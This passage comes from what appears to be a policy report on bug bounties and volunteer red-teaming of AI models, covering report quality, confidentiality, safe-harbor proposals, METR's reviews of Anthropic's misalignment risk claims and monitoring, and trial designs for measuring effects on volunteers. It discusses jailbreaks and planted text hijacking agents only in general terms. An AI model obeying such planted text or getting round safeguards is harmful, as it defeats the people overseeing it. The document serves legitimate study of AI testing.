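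Comparing curl with Google does suggest that money keeps junk reports coming. Slop had almost vanished from curl by the spring, after it stopped paying, while Google was still paying in September and still getting mostly invalid reports. People reporting to either had access to the same AI tools. But curl and Google may define "invalid" differently. Some of the reports that Google complained about in March described genuine coding mistakes in places where they could do little harm, which curl would count as bugs. curl also bans and publicly ridicules people who send slop, which is a strong deterrent in itself.

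Another response is to pay for repairs instead of discoveries. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards for many years, used to spend 80% of its money on new findings and 20% on fixing them. It stopped taking submissions in spring 2026 because faults were being found faster than they could be fixed, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Google now points people to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Stenberg had complained in *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026 that very few reporters help with a fix, so paying for repairs would fund work that the volunteers who receive the reports need help with.

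### Whether model flaws would swamp reviewers too

Reports about model flaws are even easier to generate than reports about software. A program can try thousands of rewordings of a forbidden question overnight and save every answer that looks bad. The closest figure to a confirmation rate is from Palisade Research's Misalignment Bounty, which rewarded about 3% of its entries. If each entry takes two hours to read, reviewers spend about 66 hours for every entry rewarded. This probably overstates the wasted time, because some unrewarded entries may have been genuine but not good enough for a prize.

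Repeating the test is easy but rarely decisive, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. OpenAI's safety bounty requires some attacks to work at least half the time. Suppose a reviewer runs an attack ten times and accepts it if it succeeds in five or more. He will wrongly reject an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% in 38% of cases, and wrongly accept one with a true rate of only 30% in 15% of cases. More runs reduce both errors, and software can do them with little effort, whereas a curl maintainer may have to study the code for hours.

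Software can't so easily decide whether the behaviour matters. Stenberg finds that AI tools, like human reporters, are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. curl at least has documentation of what the program should do. A reviewer who sees a homework assistant write half an essay has to decide whether it broke the developer's rule, whether anyone would be harmed, and whether the next version of the model will behave the same way.

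Companies disagree about which reports to accept. GitHub generally holds users responsible when an AI tool does something unexpected with untrusted text they gave it, including some prompt injections. OpenAI pays for reports of certain attacks in which planted text hijacks an agent, so it could reward a kind of finding that GitHub considers out of scope. Such exclusions save reviewers time but leave people who find these flaws with one fewer place to report them.

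Evidence from AI developers' own programmes is scarce. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The figure covers all Bugcrowd's clients, most of which make ordinary software. OpenAI has made only a handful of safety payments, which could mean that it received many bad reports or few reports of any kind. Google kept its bounty for AI products open when it froze its open-source one, which suggests that the AI reviewers were coping better, or at least that Google was more anxious to hear about faults in its AI products.

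AI developers have also submitted vulnerability reports. In early November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed 5, or 11%, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have created the weakness it warned about. curl had just raised its standards for what counts as a minor vulnerability, which explains part of the low rate. Still, if an AI company's own service overstates most of its findings, amateurs who pass on a chatbot's output are unlikely to do better.

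A large AI developer can hire more reviewers, which curl can't, so a backlog of reports is partly the result of its staffing choices. But Google, one of the richest companies in the world, still froze its open-source bug bounty, perhaps because people who can judge such reports are hard to find however much it pays. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, notes that the people judging the reports included open-source maintainers as well as Google's engineers.

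Volunteer testers have some protection from these problems because many of them never use the official channels. A jailbreak posted on Twitter takes up reviewers' time only if the developer goes looking for it, and other enthusiasts test it for free, much as curl now hopes outsiders will do with its minor faults. Volunteers who report to developers are more exposed. When reviewers ran short of time, GitHub stopped paying cash for low-risk findings, Google dropped rewards for less important faults, and curl became stricter about what it would call a vulnerability. An AI developer under the same pressure would probably keep its bounty for universal jailbreaks, which it can check against a fixed list of questions, and stop reading reports of the odd, hard-to-classify behaviour that hobbyists are most likely to send.

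## How confidentiality, scope and legal risk affect open research

A developer's paid programme may require testers to keep their findings secret, test only what the developer specifies, and let the developer decide what they can publish. These conditions can reduce open research even if payment doesn't change anyone's motives. Developers also impose some of them on unpaid testers, so findings might stay secret even if the payments stopped.

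### Secrecy among people who share

OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their biology jailbreak bounties to sign a non-disclosure agreement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes one OpenAI round that was limited to five questions, one model in one desktop app, and about three months.

Hobbyists learn by modifying each other's prompts, so a few confidentiality agreements can affect many people. Suppose a dozen people test chatbots together on a Discord server. They form 66 pairs who could build on each other's ideas. If three of them sign agreements and stop talking about jailbreaks, the other nine form only 36 pairs, so losing a quarter of the people removes almost half of the possible exchanges. A real group would probably lose less, since most pairs never share ideas and the three could still discuss other flaws. But developers choose people with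 a good record, who are probably the ones the others learn most from.

Secrecy also keeps other people from seeing a tester's work, so she gains no reputation from it. In the earlier invented example, a good name was worth $160 to a concerned tester before the bounty opened. The bounty cost her $80 of that and paid her an expected $50, leaving her $30 worse off. Under an agreement that hides her work, she would lose the full $160 and end up $110 worse off. With one report in five accepted, the developer would have to pay $800 for each accepted report to make up for the lost reputation, twice as much as under a public bounty. Even a one-in-300 chance of winning a $50,000 reward would make up for it, but none of Anthropic's 183 invited testers won.

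An academic has a bigger problem, because universities judge her by what she publishes. Three months on a biology bounty could leave her with nothing she can publish, even if she wins. The developer might let her publish later, but she can't count on that when she decides how to spend the term.

There is a good reason to keep these particular jailbreaks secret. One that works could help somebody make a weapon, and posting it on Reddit before the developer has a defence would make it available to anyone. Even strong advocates of open testing accept this. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that researchers keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days after they report it. The disagreement is therefore about how much secrecy should cover and how long it should last, since an agreement with no end date may prevent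 a paper from being published rather than just delay it.

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models. That makes early publication more dangerous, but a tester who can tell only one developer leaves the others undefended. In the FLARE-AI paper, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

Paid reporting isn't always secret, though, as Google's early Chrome bounties showed. Of the twelve reporting systems compared in the FLARE-AI paper, nine allowed public disclosure. The comparison included two OpenAI forms, and the paid bounty form allowed public disclosure while the unpaid form for reporting content did not.

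### Who gets in and what counts

OpenAI's biology bounty is open by application to "researchers with experience in AI red teaming, security, or biosecurity", according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. An academic can point to her papers as evidence of experience, but the hobbyist who gave his job as "inventory at a weed farm" might struggle to qualify, however good his jailbreaks were. The essay suggests giving newcomers a test environment with nothing sensitive in it, where they could show how they work.

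Developers have reasons to limit who can take part. An open invitation to attack biology safeguards could attract people who want the answers those safeguards block, as well as a flood of poor reports like the one at curl. Accepted testers can also test things that volunteers can't. For example, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic's 2025 bounty offered early access to new safeguards. Finding a weakness before release helps users more than finding it afterwards.

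OpenAI's public safety bounty takes reports from anyone, but it excludes ordinary jailbreaks as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Google's rules also exclude hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

The requirement that a flaw be repeatable affects hobbyists and academics differently. A hobbyist may get a startling answer once and never see it again. An academic expects to repeat her tests, but the failures she studies may be rare. A failure that happens once in 100 tries is far below OpenAI's 50% threshold, yet it would happen 10,000 times in a million similar conversations. OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if their impact is high, but it puts the "burden of proof" on the researcher to show that the result was not a fluke.

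A paid program with a narrow scope does little direct harm to volunteers, who can still test whatever they like without pay. The scope matters much more if the developer's legal protection covers only the same work.

### What a safe harbor would protect

AI companies' terms of service forbid much of what testers do. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around their safeguards. A company can close the account of a tester who breaks these rules and could, in principle, sue. In the United States it might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of copyright law that covers bypassing technical locks. It isn't clear that either law applies to jailbreaking a model with a prompt, but few hobbyists can afford a court case to settle the question.

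Losing an account is the more likely penalty. The researchers knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. Suspensions without refunds soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

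A small bounty doesn't offset much of this risk. Suppose a tester expects to earn $50 from a report and would lose $500 in fees and disrupted work if the company banned him. He loses money on average if the chance of a ban exceeds one in ten. A volunteer earns nothing, so his enjoyment of the work or concern about safety has to outweigh any risk of a ban.

A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. Under the 2024 proposal, a company would make a legal promise not to bring claims against anyone who followed its disclosure rules, and it would not be the only judge of who had acted in good faith. It would also make a technical promise to try not to suspend researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or an independent appeals process could restore accounts afterwards. In return, researchers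 would test only the agreed systems, protect users' privacy, and report flaws promptly.

In principle, the protection depends on how researchers behave rather than who they are, so a hobbyist could qualify as easily as a professor. But if universities did the vetting, it would be much easier for professors to qualify.

One objection to protecting researchers is that a criminal could claim to be one. Longpre and colleagues reply that anyone who claims protection would have to justify their conduct afterwards, and that the law would still apply to misuse. Reviewing conduct afterwards works well for an essay trick or a racist joke. It works less well for weapons, because someone who has obtained dangerous instructions still has them after the company rejects their justification. Developers therefore have a reason to vet biology testers in advance, but that doesn't justify leaving everyone else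 unprotected.

A company's promise also can't override criminal law. Longpre and colleagues warn in the FLARE-AI paper that a tester who gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material may break the law just by keeping the evidence, and that few reporting systems offer guidance on this.

By 2024, OpenAI had extended its safe harbor to cover "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though the exact limits remained unclear. Meta and Anthropic still reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, and they protected only traditional security work. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor. Three months later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government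 made them.

The problem remained in June 2026, when the FLARE-AI paper described safe harbor protections as "essential" and said that difficult questions about researchers' liability persisted. Longpre led both papers, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. But staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the FLARE-AI system, so those companies almost certainly know about the complaint.

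### When only paid testers have protection

If a developer protects only the people in its paid programme, volunteers are formally no worse off, because the terms of service banned their jailbreaks before the programme opened and still do. But their risk could rise in practice if the developer starts to treat membership as a sign that a tester is honest. Anthropic already wants its bounty to be the main route for jailbreak reports. A moderator who sees a suspicious account might reasonably wonder why a well-meaning owner hasn't applied. This is only a plausible risk, because nobody seems to have compared account suspensions before and after a bounty opened.

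A volunteer who fears a ban may prefer to report anonymously. Anthropic's disclosure programme on HackerOne allowed this, according to the FLARE-AI survey, but since May 2026 Anthropic has sent people to its bounty programme instead. Bounty hunters can use pseudonyms in public, but whoever pays them needs their payment details. FLARE-AI partly solves this by letting a tester write and download a report without giving a name, then decide who should get it.

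Protecting volunteers from legal action may also be an inexpensive way to attract them. The bounty hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues rated this protection above flexible work, career and community. A developer that extended it to unpaid testers would offer them something paid testers evidently value, without making anyone wonder whether they were motivated by money.

The people who have campaigned hardest for a safe harbor don't see payment as a threat to volunteer research. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress for both legal protection and government bounties on unsafe model behaviour, and wrote that "even small incentives can go a long way." The Haifa quiz experiment is a reason to doubt that claim, because students offered a very small payment per correct answer did worse than unpaid students. But the two measures solve different problems, since a safe harbor reduces the legal risk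 of testing and a bounty raises the reward.

### METR and the evidence nobody else can see

An outside reviewer can accept a lot of secrecy without being paid. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems, is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. METR counts as a volunteer because no developer pays it, although its staff are salaried professionals.

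METR uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies it assesses. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave this access as an example. A developer could withdraw access from a reviewer it disliked, much as it could stop paying a contractor.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing goals their developer didn't intend). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version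 would therefore have been too reassured, and couldn't have discovered why.

Anthropic had "the right to veto publication" of the review and to cut any part of it. It cut nothing, even though the reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" to confidently rule out misalignment.

By then Anthropic had already announced different terms for future work. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company would have no veto over the team's conclusions. The first results came out three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks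 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report, other internal data and staff |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or cut any part | Cut non-public information |
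| What Anthropic cut | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR had stronger rights in November but could show its readers less of what it relied on. This can happen because a reviewer who sees more confidential information has more that the company wants to remove. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a commercial reason, though it may also be a safety reason if faster competitors would make AI more dangerous. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

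A reviewer with access can still tell the public things it would not otherwise learn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

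Readers can't repeat METR's work the way anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. The argument applies as much to METR's own reviews as to the developers' reports.

Payment can't explain the secrecy in either case, because Anthropic didn't pay METR, which accepted restrictions in exchange for access. Payment might still have affected what the reviewers were willing to write, since a firm that needed Anthropic's fee could have hesitated to call Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic itself says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate.

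### Academics who need access

Academics also depend on developers for access, usually with far less bargaining power than METR. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues observed that most academic red teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama 2 and on OpenAI's models. Researchers could download Llama 2 and attack it on their own computers without risking account suspension. OpenAI's models were powerful and widely used, and the company often enforced its rules loosely. Access had therefore influenced what academics studied before bounties for model flaws offered them much money. Attributing every shift towards a developer's preferred subject to payment would overstate the effect of payment.

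Some developers run programmes that give researchers deeper access to a model or free credits to use it, which help because testing a model thousands of times can be expensive. But developers often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped. Klyman and colleagues add that much of the published research comes from university groups with direct connections to the companies they assess, while thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. A steady flow of academic papers is therefore weak evidence that the terms don't discourage anyone.

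These observations come from informal discussions among the people who wrote the proposal and their colleagues. They could overstate the problem, because people who write a proposal for legal protection probably have more grievances than most. They could also understate it, because the discussions left out anyone who had been too worried to start.

Fear and money can push academics in opposite directions. Longpre and colleagues saw an incentive to choose milder subjects, such as harmless prompt tricks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of more provocative images. A biology bounty instead pays and authorises people to work on one of the most dangerous subjects. It would correct a distortion in research choices if it brought in an academic who had avoided biology only because she feared losing her account, but would create one if it led another to give up studying flattery for the reward.

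The proposal also warns that AI companies could repeat what happened in social media research. Researchers who studied the platforms reported suspended accounts, cease-and-desist letters and fear of liability, and some abandoned research as a result. AI testers are in a weaker position in one respect, because many social media posts are public, while a tester usually needs an account to see a chatbot's responses. Meta later gave outside researchers access to some of its social media data through the University of Michigan. Such an arrangement lets someone other than the company choose the researchers, and it could work for AI testers, paid or unpaid.

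Some academics leave outside testing by taking a job with a developer. METR's founder wrote that fundraising limits its recruiting, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay that AI companies offer, and few university departments can find recruiting easier. A bounty might occupy an academic for a few weeks, while a job takes all her working time and puts her under her employer's rules on publication. Salaries may therefore draw far more people out of independent research than bounties do, and developers would still have to pay those salaries if they cancelled every bounty.

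## Ways of paying testers, and how to check for harm to volunteers

A developer that worries about volunteers can choose how to pay testers as well as whether to pay them. Each form of payment avoids some of the effects that people call crowding out, but not others.

| Form of payment | What it is meant to avoid | Who gains most | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each finding | Pay that has nothing to do with skill | Experienced hunters | Diversion and poor reports |
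| Contest prize | A lasting pull away from testers' own projects | A few winners | Most entrants earn nothing |
| Salaried contract | Guesswork sent in for money | People with a known record | Testers lose control over what they study and publish |
| Grant or computing credits in advance | Developers choosing the subject | Academics and others with ideas of their own | Work drifts towards the funder's interests |
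| Reward that can go to charity | Looking greedy | Testers with another income | Little help for anyone who needs the money |
| Public credit | Money replacing other motives | Newcomers and people building a name | Frequent awards lose their value |

### Paying for results

A bounty that pays more for better findings has a slight advantage over payment for time, because rewards for good work did the least harm in the experiments that Deci and colleagues pooled.

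Bounties can be cheap, too. In the first year of its bounties for generative AI products, Google got over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000, or about $360 a report, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Roughly one in six reports led to a fix, so each fix cost a little over $2,000, not counting the wages of the people who read the reports.

Most of the money probably goes to people who know what a developer will accept. To earn the top reward from OpenAI's safety bounty, a tester must include clear steps for dealing with the problem, according to SecurityWeek. A professional can do that more easily than a hobbyist. OpenAI's biology bounty, by contrast, may give smaller awards for partial successes. These could stop testers from feeling that they had wasted their time, as long as the awards aren't so small that testers find them insulting.

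A contest ends on a fixed date, after which testers can go back to their own projects. In Anthropic's public contest of February 2025, participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The prizes work out at about $15 for each hour participants spent, a low rate because Anthropic paid only four of them.

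Live events for invited experts end on a fixed date as well, but cost much more. In 2025 Google held four and paid nearly $3 million for about 380 reports, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The AI event, in Tokyo, cost about $5,700 per report, about sixteen times the average in the first year of the AI bounties. The invited researchers may well have found more serious faults, so the higher price doesn't mean Google got worse value.

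In early 2023, only Twitter and OpenAI had run bounties for AI harms. *AI Safety Bounties*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated at the time what three larger programmes would cost.

| Design | Largest prize | Expected spending | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body rewards anyone who shows that a model has a dangerous capability | $1 million | $500,000 | 4 months |
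| A developer's panel judges entries from the public | $10,000 | $50,000 | 1 month |
| About 20 vetted testers spend a week on a developer's private systems | $100,000 | $260,000 | 6 months |

The staff times are sums of the separate tasks that Rethink Priorities listed. Its own totals, 1.5 months for the judged contest and 4 months for the vetted testers, don't match those sums, so the estimates are rough. Developers' biology bounties have since come closest to the design with vetted testers, though with smaller top prizes.

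The judged contest is the most worrying design for volunteer research. Rethink Priorities expected the contest's prizes to attract mainly people who would test models for fun anyway. The developer would then pay volunteers for testing they already did, and might keep their findings private. Rethink Priorities also warned that bounties could lead people to post fewer jailbreaks publicly.

This design was modeled on OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries and gave 20 people $500 each in credits for OpenAI's models. That is about $7 an entry, but one researcher told Rethink Priorities that OpenAI's researchers had learned nothing valuable from the entries, and mostly blamed the contest's setup. OpenAI had not published the entries when Rethink Priorities wrote its report, and without the contest, people might have posted some of them online.

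### Paying for time

A tester on a salary earns the same whether or not she finds anything, so she has no reason to send in guesses. She also has time to follow up an odd result. In open-source software, Rust volunteers whom companies hired kept contributing at about the same rate, which is fairly encouraging. But a salaried job takes up more of a tester's time than any other form of paid testing, and Rethink Priorities notes that people who test their own employer's systems have a conflict of interest. Using an outside firm removes some of that conflict, though the firm may still want the next contract.

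Developers rarely publish what they pay such firms. Rethink Priorities' estimate for vetted testers is $13,000 per person for a week, or about $325 an hour, which gives some idea of what skilled people's time costs, although most of the money would be prizes. That hourly figure is more than twenty times what Anthropic's contest cost per hour.

Grants and computing credits given in advance let testers choose their own subject. They help most when someone has a good idea but can't afford to test it. A credit removes an expense instead of adding a wage, so it might be less likely to turn a hobby into a job, though none of the experiments described so far tested this. It probably costs the developer less than its face value if the developer has idle computers. However, it pays only for tests of that developer's own models, so it can still draw an academic away from testing a competitor's.

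The closest evidence on giving money without instructions comes from GitHub Sponsors, and it is mixed. Signing up encouraged programmers to start new projects, but those who received money then opened fewer public reports of problems. A grant from a developer may likewise change what testers do, even if it comes without instructions.

Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI, suggested a compromise to Rethink Priorities. A tester proposes a kind of flaw and a way to demonstrate it, and the organiser says what it would pay for a successful demonstration. One example was showing that GPT-4 flatters users to different degrees depending on their apparent gender. An academic who studies flattery could then earn a reward without switching to biology. The developer would pay only for success, but its staff would have to read every proposal, and it could still reject proposals it found embarrassing.

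### Charity and public credit

Letting testers send a reward to charity costs a developer about as much as paying them directly. The evidence for it comes mainly from the Swedish blood-donation experiment, where the overall difference could have been due to chance. A charity option is easy to add to a bounty but is unlikely to have much effect, especially on testers who mainly want to look clever.

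Better evidence supports public credit. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested it on the German-language Wikipedia, where many new volunteers soon stop editing. Each month for eleven months, she and a group of experienced editors screened out vandals, advertisers and other unsuitable accounts. A random draw then picked 150 of the remaining accounts, usually about 370, to receive an award called "Edelweiss with Star". Winners got a picture and a message on their personal page and a mention on an official list. The award carried no money, and it couldn't help winners find a job because people edit under pseudonyms.

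| Newcomers who were active | With award | Without award |
|---|---|---|
| In the following month | 42% | 35% |
| In the following month, counting only edits to articles | 36% | 32% |
| In the fourth quarter afterwards | 26% | 23% |
| In the fifth quarter afterwards | 21% | 20% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Winners were also more likely to join discussions with other editors (19% against 13%), which suggests that the award made them feel part of the community.

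Gallus warned against relying too heavily on one surprising result. If researchers tested 100 ideas of which only 10 were right, large experiments would confirm nearly all 10. But at the usual threshold for statistical significance, they would also confirm about 4 or 5 of the 90 wrong ones, so only 69% of the confirmed ideas would be right. Gallus's main result was much stronger than that threshold requires, which makes a fluke less likely.

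The awards Gallus studied surprised people who had already done the work. An award that a developer announces in advance is more like a prize, and people may start to work for it. Gallus also didn't measure the effect on newcomers who got nothing, most of whom probably never knew the award existed. In a group as small as the public jailbreakers, everyone would know about it. Awards also lose their value if everybody has one, so a developer can't solve this problem by giving every reporter a badge.

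Even so, the method takes few resources. The main task was checking around 500 accounts by hand each month. AI developers already have some of what they would need. When Anthropic makes a security fault public, it will name the people who reported it, if they agree. Participants in its biology bounty may say that Anthropic selected them, but they need its permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Credit may do more good if people can see it next to the work. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that the wish for a good reputation was associated with greater effort mainly on platforms that display points, ranks or badges.

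### What a developer should count

Most of the evidence on these forms of payment comes from other fields. A developer could measure how its own programme affects volunteers, but it would need to start collecting data before it announced any rewards.

To check for harm to volunteers, an AI developer would need to count the jailbreaks and other flaws that people post publicly as well as those they submit through its forms. It should do this for about a year, because a new model can set off a burst of posts unrelated to payment. The work is manageable. If volunteers make 80 reports a month and each takes fifteen minutes to find and classify, a year's count takes 240 hours.

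The number of people writing reports matters as well as the number of reports. If a dozen enthusiasts write half of all reports and two of them stop after having babies, the total falls by about 8% even if pay hasn't changed.

Once rewards begin, unpaid reports may fall only because volunteers are being paid for the same work or have signed confidentiality agreements. The developer therefore also has to track the people in its first count and count all their reports, paid and unpaid.

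The developer should track those people in three separate groups. If people who have earned a reward do less unpaid work, they may have diverted their effort to paid work or lost motivation. If people who tried for a reward and failed do less, they may also be disappointed. A fall among people who never tried for one suggests a spillover. Some volunteers always leave, so the developer also needs to know how many used to leave in an ordinary year. Wang and colleagues handled a similar problem at Google by comparing veterans' share of the faults after rewards rose with their share in earlier six-month periods.

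Surveys can help separate diversion from lost motivation. The developer would ask the same people how much they enjoy testing, and why they do it, before it announces the programme and again a year later. If people who now post less still enjoy the work as much, they have probably been diverted. People who quit are the least likely to answer the second survey, so a developer that hears only from those who stayed will underestimate the loss of motivation. It should also compare the answers with what people did, since motives predict contributors' intentions better than their actions.

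### Starting payment by lot

Comparing counts from before and after payment starts can't show whether payment caused a change, because the models change too. A fairer test would be to pick some kinds of flaw at random and start paying for those earlier than the others.

In a hypothetical example, a developer lists eight kinds of flaw, each of which draws 10 unpaid reports a month. The list excludes any flaw so dangerous that the developer wants to start paying for reports of it at once. The developer picks four kinds at random and pays for reports of those from January, then starts paying for the other four a year later. Each group of four would normally yield 480 unpaid reports a year. If payment reduces unpaid reports by 15%, the group with rewards would yield 408 in the first year.

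The gap of 72 could still be luck. When reports arrive independently, the variance of a yearly count is about equal to the count itself, so the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is

√(408 + 480) ≈ 29.8

The gap is 72 / 29.8 ≈ 2.4 standard errors. If payment had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in fifty. But even if the true fall were 15%, about a third of trials this size would produce a gap too small to count as significant. Running the trial for 16 months instead of 12 would reduce that to a fifth, and would also leave time for flaws that take months to find.

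Volunteers' reports aren't independent, though, because when someone discovers a trick, friends try variations and report those too. If every discovery leads to four reports, 480 reports represent only 120 separate discoveries. The standard error doubles to about 60, so the gap of 72 is only 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in four. It would take four years of data to regain the original statistical strength.

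Uneven bursts are worse. If nine discoveries in ten lead to one report each and the tenth goes viral and leads to 31, the average is still four reports per discovery, but the standard error is almost five times the original and the gap is half a standard error. The developer can avoid much of this added error by counting distinct discoveries, or the people who make them, instead of every report.

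Randomly choosing which kinds of flaw earn rewards also gives a more reliable test when there are more kinds. With only two, the one with rewards would have a 50% chance of getting fewer unpaid reports even if rewards had no effect. With eight, there are 70 ways to pick four, so the chance that the four with rewards would also be the four with the fewest unpaid reports is only 1 in 70.

More reports or more kinds of flaw won't help if volunteers switch from one kind of flaw to another. The next table shows the number of unpaid reports per year in three cases.

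| What volunteers do | Four kinds with rewards | Four kinds without | Gap in the trial | Reports lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those working on paid kinds do 15% less | 408 | 480 | 72 | 72 |
| Those working on paid kinds move that 15% to the unpaid kinds | 408 | 552 | 144 | 0 |
| Everybody does 15% less | 408 | 408 | 0 | 144 |

The gap is largest when no work has been lost and zero when the loss is greatest. The trial would miss a drop in everyone's work, which might happen if the mere news of a bounty put volunteers off, or if people stopped looking for the unpaid kinds of flaw to look for the paid ones.

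Tracking individuals would show who had moved. Choosing kinds of flaw that need different skills would reduce movement, since Google's researchers shifted between tiers of the same programme but hardly ever between separate programmes. To detect a general decline, the developer would have to compare its total reports with the previous year's, and with reports about the models of another company that had not changed its rewards. That comparison is weaker because the companies would not be chosen at random to change their rewards or keep them.

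An invitation-only programme could draw lots among people instead. OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, for example, had far more applicants than winners, and many applicants to such a programme are probably about equally good. If the developer picked the winners at random from a shortlist, it could compare their later unpaid work with that of the other shortlisted applicants. However, the losers might do less unpaid work out of disappointment, which would hide any drop that payment caused in the winners' unpaid work. Gallus avoided this problem because the newcomers in her study had not applied for anything.

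### What developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published counts of unpaid reports from before and after they began to pay. The figures they do release describe their paid programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* gives the number of security faults OpenAI has rewarded, which doesn't show whether volunteers kept working or stopped. Google's total from the first year of its AI bounties comes without an earlier figure for comparison.

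Two recent changes could have tested the effect of payment, but neither provides a good comparison. When Anthropic closed its disclosure programme in May 2026, it directed people reporting any kind of security fault to its bounty the same day. Its records could show whether the number of reports changed, but it left no kind of fault unpaid for comparison. OpenAI left some flaws unpaid, including ordinary jailbreaks, when it opened its safety bounty in March. But it paid mainly for problems with agents, a fast-growing type of product, so reports of those would probably have increased even without rewards.

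*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends that developers study whether their bounties help, since the difference might be negligible. Such a study could include volunteers at little extra cost, but it would have to wait for a programme that pays enough people to be noticed. In its first months, OpenAI's safety bounty paid too few people for even a well-designed trial to detect much.
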